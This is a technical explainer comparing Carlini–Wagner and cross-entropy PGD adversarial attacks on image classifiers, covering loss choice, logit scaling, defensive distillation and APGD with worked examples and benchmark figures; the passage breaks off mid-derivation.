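# Carlini–Wagner attacks and cross-entropy PGD: changing a classification versus keeping the perturbation small

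## Two ways to pose the search for an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier mislabel it. The standard examples are images. A neural network might label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that looks the same to the eye. Researchers construct such inputs mainly to measure how easily an attacker could fool a model. The algorithms that construct them are called adversarial attacks.

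Two of these attacks have become reference points. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) proposed an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It minimises the sum of two terms, one for the size of the change and one for how far the classifier is from the desired mistake. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used projected gradient descent (PGD), which limits the size of the change and then raises the classifier's error as much as it can within that limit. In both attacks, a larger change makes a wrong label easier to get but takes the image further from the original.

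### The classifier and the perturbation

A grey-scale image with d pixels is a list x of d brightness values between 0 and 1; a colour image has three such values per pixel. From x the network computes one raw score for every class. These scores are the logits, z₁(x) to z_C(x) for C classes, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

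p_i(x) = exp(z_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(z_j(x))

It is usual to read p_i as the probability that the network gives to class i. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, which is also the one with the highest logit, since softmax keeps the scores in order. If y is the true class, the quantity an attacker cares about is the margin, the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit:

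m(x) = max over i ≠ y of z_i(x) − z_y(x)

The margin is positive exactly when the network misclassifies x.

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of d changes, and submits x + δ. Every entry of x + δ must lie between 0 and 1, a requirement called the pixel box, because otherwise the result is not an image. Stored images also allow only 256 levels per value. Carlini and Wagner ignore the levels during the search and round at the end. If the rounded image is no longer adversarial, they repair it by changing one pixel value at a time.

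A norm measures the size of δ. Four are in common use:

- l0 counts the entries that change at all.
- l1 adds up the absolute changes.
- l2 is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes.
- l∞ is the largest single change, so a limit on it restricts each pixel but not the number of pixels.

Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly measures what people notice, and they do not judge which is best. The choice of norm affects what the perturbation looks like. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, compares l1 perturbations, which change a few pixels strongly, to salt-and-pepper noise. It compares l2 and l∞ perturbations, which change all pixels slightly, to a blur that viewers cannot make out.

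Both attacks assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters. The attacker can then compute the gradient of a loss with respect to the pixels, using the same backpropagation that training uses for the parameters. This gradient indicates which pixels to brighten and which to darken. Carlini and Wagner call the assumption conservative and realistic because earlier work had shown that an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack it, and transfer the results to the original model.

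An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label t. Carlini and Wagner consider only targeted attacks. They regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. An attack can also combine the two. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) uses a target to steer an untargeted search and counts any misclassification found along the way.

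### Two objectives, two reductions

Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of about a hundred attack implementations, write the search as one problem with two objectives:

minimise ( L(x + δ, y), ‖δ‖ ) subject to x + δ in the pixel box

Here L is a loss that is high while the classifier is right and low once it is wrong. In general no single δ minimises both entries. The zero perturbation has the smallest norm but does not change the classification, while the δ with the lowest loss tends to be large. The best trade-offs form a frontier, which gives the lowest loss an attacker can reach at each perturbation size. Gradient methods optimise a single number, so an attack has to reduce the pair to one objective. There are two standard ways to do this.

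A fixed-budget attack turns the norm into a limit. With the sign of L reversed, so that a higher loss means a worse mistake, the problem is:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ in the pixel box

The number ε is the budget. For a targeted attack, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, minimise the loss for the target class t instead, changing only the label and the sign.

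A minimum-norm attack turns the misclassification into the condition:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to m(x + δ) > 0 and x + δ in the pixel box

A targeted version requires class t to have the highest logit. The smallest δ lies on the boundary where two classes tie, and any step past that boundary causes a misclassification.

At a given ε, a fixed-budget attack either fools the classifier on an image or fails to, and the share of images the classifier still gets right is its robust accuracy at ε. A minimum-norm attack instead returns a distance for each image. Scionis and colleagues use these distances to plot robust accuracy as a curve over all budgets. Robust accuracy at each ε is the share of images whose distance exceeds ε, and images the model misclassifies without any perturbation have distance zero. Both methods can overestimate robustness, because a fixed-budget attack can miss an adversarial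 example that exists, and the distance from a successful minimum-norm attack is only an upper bound on the true minimum.

The two problems also differ in how narrowly they determine the solution. Liang, Liang and colleagues point out in *Implications of Solution Patterns on Adversarial Robustness* that people usually set ε well above the distance to the nearest misclassified point. The allowed region then contains infinitely many perturbations that cause misclassification, all equally good if only the wrong label matters. A minimum-norm problem can also have several solutions, but they all have the same size.

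The two problems grew out of different concerns. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published in 2013, wanted to get malicious PDF files past a detector. They argued that shifting the threshold easily stops a file that only just crosses the decision boundary, so they looked for the most confident mistake within a maximum distance. Also in 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked how stable image networks are, and for that question it is natural to look for the smallest change that alters the classification. According to *Wild Patterns*, they had expected visible changes to the object or the background and found nearly imperceptible ones. Carlini and Wagner kept the minimum-norm problem. Mądry and colleagues returned to a fixed set of allowed perturbations because it comes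 with a guarantee. If even the highest loss in the set is small, no allowed perturbation fools the network. Finding that highest loss is hard, and PGD only approximates it.

### A five-pixel example

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how the two problems are related. Take an image of five pixels, all at 0.5, and a linear classifier with two classes. Under a perturbation δ the true class leads the other class by

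2 − w·δ, with w = (3, −2, 1, 1, 1)

where w·δ stands for 3δ₁ − 2δ₂ + δ₃ + δ₄ + δ₅. The margin is the negative of the lead, w·δ − 2. On the unaltered image the lead is 2, which softmax turns into a probability of about 0.88 for the true class. The attacker has to raise w·δ to 2, where the classes tie, and then a hair further.

Suppose first that we measure the perturbation's size by its l2 norm, or length. For a given length, the perturbation that points along w gives the largest w·δ, which is the length of w times the length of δ. The length of w is √(9 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 4, so the smallest perturbation that achieves w·δ = 2 has length 2/4 = 0.5. It is δ = w/8 = (0.375, −0.25, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125), which changes each pixel in proportion to its weight.

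Under l∞ each pixel may move by up to ε, and moving one pixel by less than the others does not make the perturbation smaller. The best choice therefore moves every pixel by the full ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Then w·δ equals ε times the l1 norm of w. That norm is 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, so a tie needs ε = 2/8 = 0.25, and the perturbation is (0.25, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Its l2 length is 0.56, which is longer than the l2 solution, but its largest change is smaller than the l2 solution's 0.375.

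The pixel box doesn't change either of these solutions, but it does change the l1 solution. Without the box, the smallest l1 change would brighten only the first pixel, which has the largest weight, by 2/3. That pixel starts at 0.5, so it can rise by only 0.5, which raises w·δ to 1.5. The remaining 0.5 has to come from darkening the second pixel by 0.25. The l1 distance is therefore 0.75 rather than 0.67, and the l0 distance is two pixels rather than one.

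The frontier is a straight line in this example. The lowest lead the attacker can reach is 2 − 8r with an l∞ perturbation of size r. With an l2 perturbation it is 2 − 4r, until the first pixel reaches 1 at r = 2/3. A minimum-norm attack searches for the r at which the line crosses zero, while a fixed-budget attack sets r = ε and evaluates the lead there. With an l∞ budget of 0.1, the lead is still 1.2 and the prediction doesn't change. With a budget of 0.3, the lead is −0.4 and the classifier is wrong.

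Real networks are not linear, but treating them as linear is a milder simplification here than it may seem. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues found that reducing accuracy on handwritten digits to zero took an average distortion of 0.062 for a lightly regularised linear classifier and 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Carlini and Wagner followed the straight line from an image to its adversarial version for 1,000 test images from each of two datasets, and found that the target-class logit changed almost linearly along it, with a correlation above 0.9.

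### Loss and size control are separate choices

The label "CW versus PGD" merges two decisions that have little to do with each other.

The predicted class jumps from one label to another and has no useful gradient, so an attack needs to optimize a smooth loss instead. One option is cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the log of the probability given to a class. The alternative is a loss built directly on the margin.

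The other decision is how to limit the size of δ. The attack can penalise the size by minimising a weighted sum of the norm and the loss, which does not fix the final size in advance. It can instead constrain the size, so that anything up to ε carries no penalty and anything larger is forbidden. PGD enforces the constraint by moving the result of each gradient step to the nearest allowed point.

All four combinations exist. Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty, minimising c‖δ‖ plus the loss for a target class, usually cross-entropy, with L-BFGS, an optimisation method that can handle the pixel box directly. Carlini and Wagner kept the penalty but replaced cross-entropy with a clipped margin loss, which stops decreasing once the target class is far enough ahead. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, call this the only difference between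 the two formulations, but the placement of the weight c also differs. Szegedy and colleagues put it on the norm, while Carlini and Wagner put it on the loss, so a large c in one formula has the same effect as a small c in the other.

Mądry and colleagues used both of the remaining combinations. Their main attack maximises cross-entropy under an l∞ constraint. For the rows marked "CW" in their results tables, they used PGD to optimise the loss that Carlini and Wagner suggested, under the same constraint.

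| | Size as a penalty | Size as a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Szegedy and colleagues, with L-BFGS | Mądry and colleagues, main PGD attack |
| Margin loss | Carlini and Wagner | Mądry and colleagues, rows marked "CW" |

In a table of robust accuracies, "CW" often means only the Carlini–Wagner loss, not the full attack. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues report 45.8% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and 46.8% under "CW" with 30 steps. These figures compare two losses, with different step counts, at the same budget. They do not show whether a penalty works better than a constraint. A less ambiguous name is "PGDCW", which *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) uses for PGD on the unclipped margin.

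Later work treats the loss as a replaceable component. Pintor and colleagues state a single constrained problem and list cross-entropy and a logit-difference loss as two options for it. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) runs PGD and an automated variant, APGD, with three losses on 43 models. Changing the loss can also affect more than the success rate. Liang and colleagues solved the fixed-budget problem on 500 ImageNet images with cross-entropy and again with a margin loss. They found that the loss affected how the perturbation was spread over the pixels, even with the same norm and solver. The effect was stronger with a general-purpose constrained solver than with APGD.

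## What cross-entropy and the margin loss reward

The margin loss directly rewards a positive margin, which an attack needs to change the classification. Cross-entropy rewards lowering the true class's probability, which usually but not always raises the margin. How much the two losses differ in what they reward depends on the number of classes and the scale of the logits.

### How closely cross-entropy tracks the margin

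In terms of the logits, the cross-entropy for the true class y is:

CE = −log p_y = log(1 + Σ_{i ≠ y} exp(z_i − z_y))

The sum has one term for each of the C − 1 wrong classes. The largest term is e^m, where m is the margin, so the whole sum lies between e^m and (C − 1)e^m. This gives two bounds:

log(1 + e^m) ≤ CE ≤ log(1 + (C − 1)e^m)

Cross-entropy is close to the lower bound when one wrong class has almost all the remaining probability, and it equals the upper bound when all the wrong classes are equally probable.

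Setting m = 0 turns the bounds into two thresholds. If cross-entropy is below ln 2, about 0.69, the margin must be negative and the prediction is correct. If it is above ln C, the margin must be positive and the prediction is wrong. Equivalently, the true class must rank first if its probability is above 1/2, and cannot rank first if its probability is below 1/C. Between the thresholds, cross-entropy does not determine whether the prediction is correct. That range runs from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten classes, and from 0.69 to 6.91 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With two classes, the thresholds are equal and cross-entropy is exactly log(1 + e^m). This rises whenever m does, so both losses lead to the same perturbation, and there was no need to distinguish them in the five-pixel example.

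Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) illustrate the undecided range with two sets of class probabilities in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. In the first, every class has a probability close to 1/C and the true class is slightly ahead, so the prediction is correct even though cross-entropy is near ln C. In the second, the true class has a probability slightly below half and one wrong class is slightly above half, so the prediction is wrong, with cross-entropy only near ln 2. With ten classes and true-class probabilities of 0.11 and 0.49, cross-entropy is 2.21 for the correct prediction and 0.71 for the error, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would choose the correct prediction.

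Robey and colleagues trace the problem to using a training loss for an attack. If a wrong prediction counts as an error of 1 and a correct one as 0, cross-entropy divided by ln 2 is never below the error. Minimizing this upper bound in training forces the average error down, but maximizing it in an attack need not raise the error. They add that the loss can grow arbitrarily large while the prediction stays correct. For cross-entropy, this is true only if the number of classes can also grow. With ten classes, an attack that raises cross-entropy above ln 10, about 2.30, has succeeded.

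The sign of the margin shows whether a perturbation causes an error. If the largest margin within the budget is positive, the perturbation that reaches it causes an error, and if it is negative, no allowed perturbation does. Robey and colleagues prove this for any classifier, but the guarantee applies only to the global maximum, which gradient steps may miss.

### A three-class counterexample

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, gives an example small enough to solve by hand. The input is (x₁, x₂), and the three logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. At the input (0, −1) the logits are (1, 0, 0), so the classifier correctly predicts class 1. The attacker can change the input by at most 0.8 in l2 norm, with no other limit on its values.

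A perturbation (a, b) changes the logits to (1 − b, −a, a). Increasing b lowers the true class. Moving a away from zero raises one wrong class and lowers the other by the same amount. The cross-entropy is

CE = log(1 + (e^a + e^(−a)) · e^(b − 1))

and maximising it amounts to maximising ln cosh(a) + b, where cosh(a) is the average of e^a and e^(−a). The first term is at most a²/2. On a circle of radius r, however, a sideways move of a costs at least a²/(2r) in b. With r = 0.8 the cost is greater than the gain, so the best choice is to spend the whole budget on b. The margin for class 3 is a + b − 1, which is largest when a and b are equal.

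| Loss maximised | Perturbation | Logits | Probability of true class | Cross-entropy | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.38 | 0.97 | −0.20 | Class 1, correct |
| Margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.13 | Class 3, wrong |

With three classes, a cross-entropy between 0.69 and 1.10 doesn't determine whether the input is misclassified. Both perturbations give cross-entropies in this range, and the one with the higher cross-entropy fails to change the classification.

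Restarting the search does not help, because (0, 0.8) is the only local maximum of cross-entropy. Misclassified points fill about 5% of the allowed disc, so a random start could land on one, but further steps would move away from it unless the attack saved that point. The same failure occurs at every budget between 0.71 and 1. Below 0.71, no misclassified point is within reach. Above 1, the maximum cross-entropy exceeds ln 3, which guarantees that the point reaching that maximum is misclassified.

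A targeted attack avoids the problem here. Minimising the cross-entropy for class 3 leads to a perturbation of about (0.68, 0.43), where class 3 is ahead by 0.1. The untargeted version goes wrong because it adds up the two wrong classes, although only one of them has to score higher than the correct class.

### Where the gradient vanishes

The gradients show both what each loss pushes towards and how hard it pushes. Differentiating the formula for cross-entropy with respect to the pixels gives

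∇CE = Σ_{i ≠ y} p_i ∇(z_i − z_y)

while the gradient of the margin is

∇m = ∇(z_k − z_y)

where k is the highest-scoring wrong class. Each difference z_i − z_y has its own direction of steepest increase, and cross-entropy averages these directions, with the probabilities as weights. In the three-class example the directions at the starting point are (−1, 1) for class 2 and (1, 1) for class 3. The two classes have equal weight, so the sideways parts cancel and only the direction (0, 1) remains.

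The weights add up to 1 − p_y, so the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as p_y approaches 1. If the classifier gives the true class a probability of 0.9999, the gradient is about a ten-thousandth of its full length. This happens before the attack has succeeded, when the gradient is most needed. Once p_y is close to 0, the gradient is back at full length and the attack keeps lowering p_y.

For a targeted attack the pattern is reversed. The attacker lowers −log p_t for a target class t, and the downhill direction is

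Σ_{i ≠ t} p_i ∇(z_t − z_i)

These weights add up to 1 − p_t. When the network confidently classifies an image correctly, p_t is near 0 and p_y is near 1, so the negative gradient of the loss is almost exactly ∇(z_t − z_y). It shrinks toward zero only when z_t is far above the other logits, which makes p_t close to 1.

| Attack with cross-entropy | Before success | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, raising the loss for the true class | Gradient vanishes if p_y is near 1 | Gradient remains |
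| Targeted, lowering the loss for the target class | Gradient remains | Gradient vanishes as p_t approaches 1 |

In exact arithmetic, a small gradient would do little harm to PGD, because under an l∞ budget PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But computers store numbers with limited precision. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) study the resulting errors in cross-entropy gradients in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. One source of error is underflow, where a positive number too small to store becomes 0. For the exponential e^(−λ), this happens once λ exceeds 16.6 in 16-bit arithmetic, 103.3 in 32-bit and 744.4 in 64-bit. A wrong class whose logit trails by more than this contributes nothing to the gradient.

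Rounding causes trouble much earlier, because in 32-bit arithmetic p_y rounds to exactly 1 once the true-class logit leads by about 17. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that logit, p_y − 1, then becomes 0, while the derivatives for the wrong classes are still tiny positive numbers. The computed gradient keeps the terms that raise the wrong-class logits but loses the one that lowers the true-class logit, so its signs can be wrong.

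Yu and colleagues bound the relative error by dividing the rounding precision by the size of the gradient term that matters for success. They treat targeted and untargeted attacks separately, before and after success. Scaling up the logits eventually increases the error in the two cases where the table has a vanishing gradient, but reduces it in the other two until underflow occurs.

### Defensive distillation

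Defensive distillation depends heavily on these numerical effects. It uses two networks of the same shape. The first trains with a softmax that divides every logit by a constant T, called the temperature. The second trains at the same temperature on the first network's output probabilities for the training images, and it learns logits about T times as large as usual to make up for the division. At test time the second network runs without the division, so these logits enter the softmax at full size.

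In early tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the defence with T = 100 and found that the logits had a mean l1 norm of 482, against 5.8 for an ordinary network. The top class's probability was so close to 1 that the others usually rounded to 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. Every earlier attack they tried failed on the distilled networks, but their own attacks, which use the margin loss, succeeded on every image under l0, l2 and l∞.

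The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues can fail because of rounding. The attack is targeted, so its cross-entropy gradient should be at full length before it succeeds. The derivative of log p_t is 1/p_t times the derivative of p_t, which is itself proportional to p_t, so on paper the factors of p_t cancel. But if the program computes p_t first and it rounds to 0, they can't cancel, and L-BFGS stops without making progress. Carlini and Wagner found that L-BFGS worked again when they replaced cross-entropy with their logit-based loss, and that dividing the logits by T before the softmax also removed the problem. These results are better evidence about the loss than the success of their full attack, which differs from L-BFGS in other ways too.

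The fast gradient sign method shows that the explanation is incomplete. This attack, which takes a single step along the signs of the gradient, also failed at first because its gradients were almost always zero. But dividing the logits by T did not make it succeed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes a few pixels at a time. One version works directly on logits and so avoids vanishing gradients, but it also failed. It selects pixels that raise the target logit and lower the sum of all the others, so it rejects a change that raises the target logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15. That class would still not become the prediction, and the margin loss excludes it. Larger logits also make such irrelevant changes larger.

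Distillation made the adversarial perturbations somewhat larger. With randomly chosen target classes, the average l2 distance rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call the benefit marginal, which seems a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distance rose by about 80%. Even that increase is far from the near-immunity that the earlier attacks had suggested.

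### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all logits by a positive number α leaves every prediction unchanged. It scales the margin by α but changes cross-entropy nonlinearly.

If α is very small, all classes have probabilities near 1/C, and cross-entropy is approximately

ln C + α · (average logit − z_y)

This has a usable gradient, but maximising it raises the average of all the logits relative to the true one, whether or not any single class overtakes it. As α becomes very large, the bounds from the start of the section imply that CE/α approaches the margin when the margin is positive and 0 when it is negative. In this limit, cross-entropy ranks errors in the same order as the margin, but it is flat wherever the classifier is still right, so an attack has no gradient to follow there.

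The three-class counterexample depends on its small logits. Doubling them leaves every prediction unchanged but moves the cross-entropy maximiser from (0, 0.8) to about (0.48, 0.64) or its mirror image. Both new points are misclassified, so the attack now succeeds.

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports an experiment in which large logits weakened PGD with cross-entropy. The attack was run for 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues had published in 2019, with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Without division, almost every gradient entry was exactly 0 and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits was enough to give a much more accurate estimate of robust accuracy. In the paper's larger comparison, every version of PGD with cross-entropy left this network at 78.94% robust accuracy,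 barely below its 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. With the margin loss, robust accuracy was about 40%.

The margin loss is much less sensitive than cross-entropy to the scale of the logits. Multiplying the logits by α multiplies its gradient by α, which does not affect the signs that PGD uses under l∞, although an extreme scale could still cause numerical trouble. The scale does matter in the Carlini–Wagner objective, because the loss is added to a penalty on the size of the perturbation. Multiplying the logits by α then has the same effect as multiplying the weight c by α, as long as the target class is not yet ahead.

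### Losses that correct for scale

The authors of that 2020 comparison, Croce and Hein, proposed a loss that does not depend on scale at all. Their difference of logits ratio, or DLR, divides the margin by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit:

DLR = m / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1), z_(2) and so on are the logits sorted from highest to lowest. Adding a constant to every logit or multiplying them all by α leaves the ratio unchanged. On a correctly classified input it lies between −1 and 0, and on a misclassified one it is positive. A perturbation that maximises DLR within the budget therefore has the same guarantee as one that maximises the margin.

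Before an attack succeeds, DLR and the margin can still rank perturbations differently. Suppose the three highest logits are 5, 3 and 2, with the true class first. The margin is −2 and DLR is −2/3. Lowering the third logit to 1 leaves the margin at −2 but raises DLR to −1/2. DLR therefore also rewards lowering the third-highest logit, which favours inputs where only two classes have high logits.

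For a target class t, the numerator becomes z_t − z_y. With the original denominator, the ratio would be exactly −1 whenever the true class had the highest logit and the target had the third-highest, so its gradient would be zero. The targeted version therefore uses a different denominator, the highest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-highest.

An attack can also keep cross-entropy and rescale the logits first. Yu and Xu's 2023 loss, MIFPE (Minimize the Impact of Floating-Point Errors), divides all logits by the gap between the top two, so that gap is always 1 when the logits enter the softmax. It treats the divisor as a constant when differentiating. This rescaling also changes the outcome of the three-class example, where the gap at (0, 0.8) is 0.2 and the division makes the logits five times as large. The point is then no longer a maximum, and a search that starts slightly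 to one side continues to a misclassified point.

The 2025 paper by Yu and colleagues replaces the fixed gap of 1 with a value t that the attack recomputes at every step. For an untargeted attack that has not yet succeeded, t maximises

(t / gap) · (1 − p_(1))

where p_(1) is the probability of the top class after rescaling. A larger t lengthens the gradient directly but also shrinks the probabilities of the wrong classes, so there is a best value in between. With two classes it is about 1.28. The original choice of 1 was already close, which may be why the new version, T-MIFPE, changes robust accuracy by no more than 0.2 percentage points on any of the networks they tested.

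### The losses on published networks

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) contains the best-known comparison of the three older losses. It covers 43 networks from defences against l∞ attacks, with 100 iterations and five restarts for each attack. Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. PGD here is the best fixed-step version, and APGD is the variant that sets its own step size.

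| Loss | Average robust accuracy, PGD | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the loss from cross-entropy to the margin changed average robust accuracy by about 4.5 points, while changing the algorithm changed it by at most 2. But five of the 43 networks account for almost nine-tenths of the gap between losses. On each of these five, APGD gave a robust accuracy more than ten points lower with the margin loss than with cross-entropy. The most extreme is a network by Pang and colleagues, with 85.58% under cross-entropy and less than 1% under the margin loss. On the other 38 networks, the margin loss is stronger by less than one point on average. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, cross-entropy is stronger by about a point.

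DLR's advantage over the margin loss is even more concentrated. Without three of the networks, the margin loss would be slightly ahead. The paper's case for DLR rests more on DLR's worst results than on its average. On individual networks, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

For l2, the paper calls the differences between the losses marginal. That comparison covered only six networks, and cross-entropy did not collapse on any of them, so it is weak evidence that the choice of loss generally matters less under l2.

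Yu and colleagues ran a newer comparison on 30 networks, with 100 steps of PGD for each loss. On their five l2 networks, cross-entropy and the margin loss differed by less than a point, and each was stronger on some networks, which is consistent with the earlier result. The margin loss was stronger on 12 of 15 CIFAR-10 networks under l∞, mostly by one to three points. Cross-entropy was slightly stronger on all five MNIST networks.

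The results for rescaled cross-entropy are more informative. MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than the margin loss on 29 of the 30 networks. The exception was the network by Atzmon and colleagues, where the two were almost equal:

| Loss | Robust accuracy on the network by Atzmon and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.12% |
| Margin | 40.07% |
| DLR | 45.10% |
| MIFPE | 40.15% |
| T-MIFPE | 40.12% |

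Dividing the logits by a number was enough to recover nearly 39 points. This suggests that cross-entropy's worst failures come from the scale of the logits, and that adding up several wrong classes does little harm once the scale is right. It may even help, because the margin loss includes only one wrong class, and the attack can use its steps on a class that never overtakes the true one. The evidence is limited because many of the differences are below one point, all runs used a single random seed, and the experiments did not include targeted attacks.

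Targeting specific wrong classes can lower robust accuracy more than switching between untargeted losses. On a CIFAR-10 network by Kim and Wang, robust accuracy under APGD was 54.8% with cross-entropy, about 53% with the margin loss and 48.4% with DLR. Running the targeted version of DLR against each of the nine wrong classes reduced it to 35.9%.

Robey and colleagues use the same idea with the plain margin. Their Best Targeted Attack (BETA) maximises z_j − z_y separately for every wrong class j and keeps the best result. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks from the 2020 paper, and ran about five times as fast on average. APGD with a targeted loss and the same number of steps did as well or slightly better on all nine, so the result is stronger evidence for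 trying every class than for choosing the margin over DLR.

Cross-entropy has a clear advantage against classifiers with random components, whose prediction for the same image can change from one run to the next. A perturbation that barely crosses the decision boundary may fail on the next run. An attack that maximises cross-entropy keeps lowering the probability of the true class after the prediction has changed, so the error is more likely to persist. In each of nine tests of such defences in the 2020 paper, APGD with cross-entropy gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD with DLR, by 0.6 to 5.4 points.

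## Why loss maximisation ends at the corners of the allowed region

Cross-entropy and the margin can send an attack in different directions, but neither loss penalises the size of the perturbation. In a fixed-budget attack, only the constraint limits the size. PGD therefore tends to use the whole budget, and under l∞ it tends to push almost every pixel to its limit, even when a much smaller change would change the label.

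### PGD step by step

Under an l∞ budget ε, PGD works as follows:

1. Set δ to zero, or choose every entry at random between −ε and ε and clip x + δ to the pixel box.
2. Compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels at x + δ.
3. Move every entry of δ by a step size α, up where g is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project the result, which means replacing it with the nearest allowed perturbation.
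5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

As a formula, steps 3 and 4 are

δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(g))

where Π is the projection. The recipe has hardly changed since 2017. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, uses one random start and 20 steps on cross-entropy.

Step 3 ignores how large the gradient entries are because the budget is in l∞. If no entry may move by more than α, the loss rises fastest, to a first approximation, when every entry moves by exactly α. Croce and Hein (2021) explain in *Mind the Box* that other norms lead to other steps. Under l2 the best step points along g, and under l1 it changes only the entry with the largest gradient.

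To project onto the allowed region under l∞, the attack clips each entry δ_i to the range from max(−ε, −x_i) to min(ε, 1 − x_i). Liang et al. (2023) prove in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that clipping to the budget and to the pixel box gives the same result in either order. Under l2 the order matters. Shrinking δ to length ε and clipping it to the box always gives an allowed perturbation, but generally not the nearest one. Carlini and Wagner use a change of variables to avoid projecting onto the pixel box.

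A fixed step size can make PGD repeat the same sequence of perturbations. If PGD starts from zero with α = ε/4, each pixel's change can take only nine values, unless clipping to the valid pixel range produces others. Each step depends only on the current perturbation, so if PGD returns to an earlier one, it repeats the same steps forever. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) stop the attack when this happens. With a limit of 1,000 steps per image, this cut the number of steps by about 90% on four of five ImageNet networks without changing the robust accuracy. On two CIFAR-100 networks, the reduction was less than 2%.

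### What APGD changes

APGD, the automated variant of PGD from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, keeps the gradient step and the projection but adds momentum. Each move combines 75% of the new projected step with 25% of the previous move, followed by another projection. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the l∞ region, and at each checkpoint the attack either halves it or leaves it unchanged. In a 100-step run, the checkpoints are at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

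APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it did not change it at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since, which can be a sign of a loop. After halving, the attack restarts from the best perturbation found so far. It therefore explores the region with large steps first, then refines the best result with smaller ones.

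The 2020 paper compared APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 of 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the margin loss. But when Doldo and colleagues tested seven CIFAR networks with cross-entropy, plain PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than APGD on five, and by 7 to 11 points on four of those. The average difference in the 2020 paper was only about one point, so the setup may explain more of the gap than the step rule does.

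### Why a smaller perturbation earns nothing

PGD does not search for the smallest adversarial perturbation, as *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes, because its constraint does not penalise size within the budget.

A larger perturbation can usually raise the loss further. If δ is strictly inside the allowed region and the gradient is not zero, a short enough step along the gradient stays inside and raises the loss. A maximum can therefore lie in the interior only where the gradient is zero. Raising ε can't lower the maximum loss, because the larger region contains the smaller one.

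The objective stays the same after the label changes, so only a stopping rule ends the search early. The margin's gradient does not depend on which side of the decision boundary the image is on, and the gradient of untargeted cross-entropy is largest after the image is misclassified. Doldo and colleagues point out that the standard PGD code in three popular libraries has no stopping rule and runs all its steps even after the attack succeeds.

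PGD can return a perturbation smaller than the budget if it stops when the label changes, before the loss reaches its maximum. On an undefended ImageNet network, with ε = 4/255 and steps of ε/4, PGD needed a median of three steps to change the label. An attack that started at zero and stopped after three steps would have moved each pixel by at most 3ε/4.

### The corner argument

Suppose first that the loss is linear in the perturbation, so that it equals a constant plus g·δ. Under an l∞ budget,

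g·δ = Σ_i g_i δ_i ≤ ε Σ_i |g_i|

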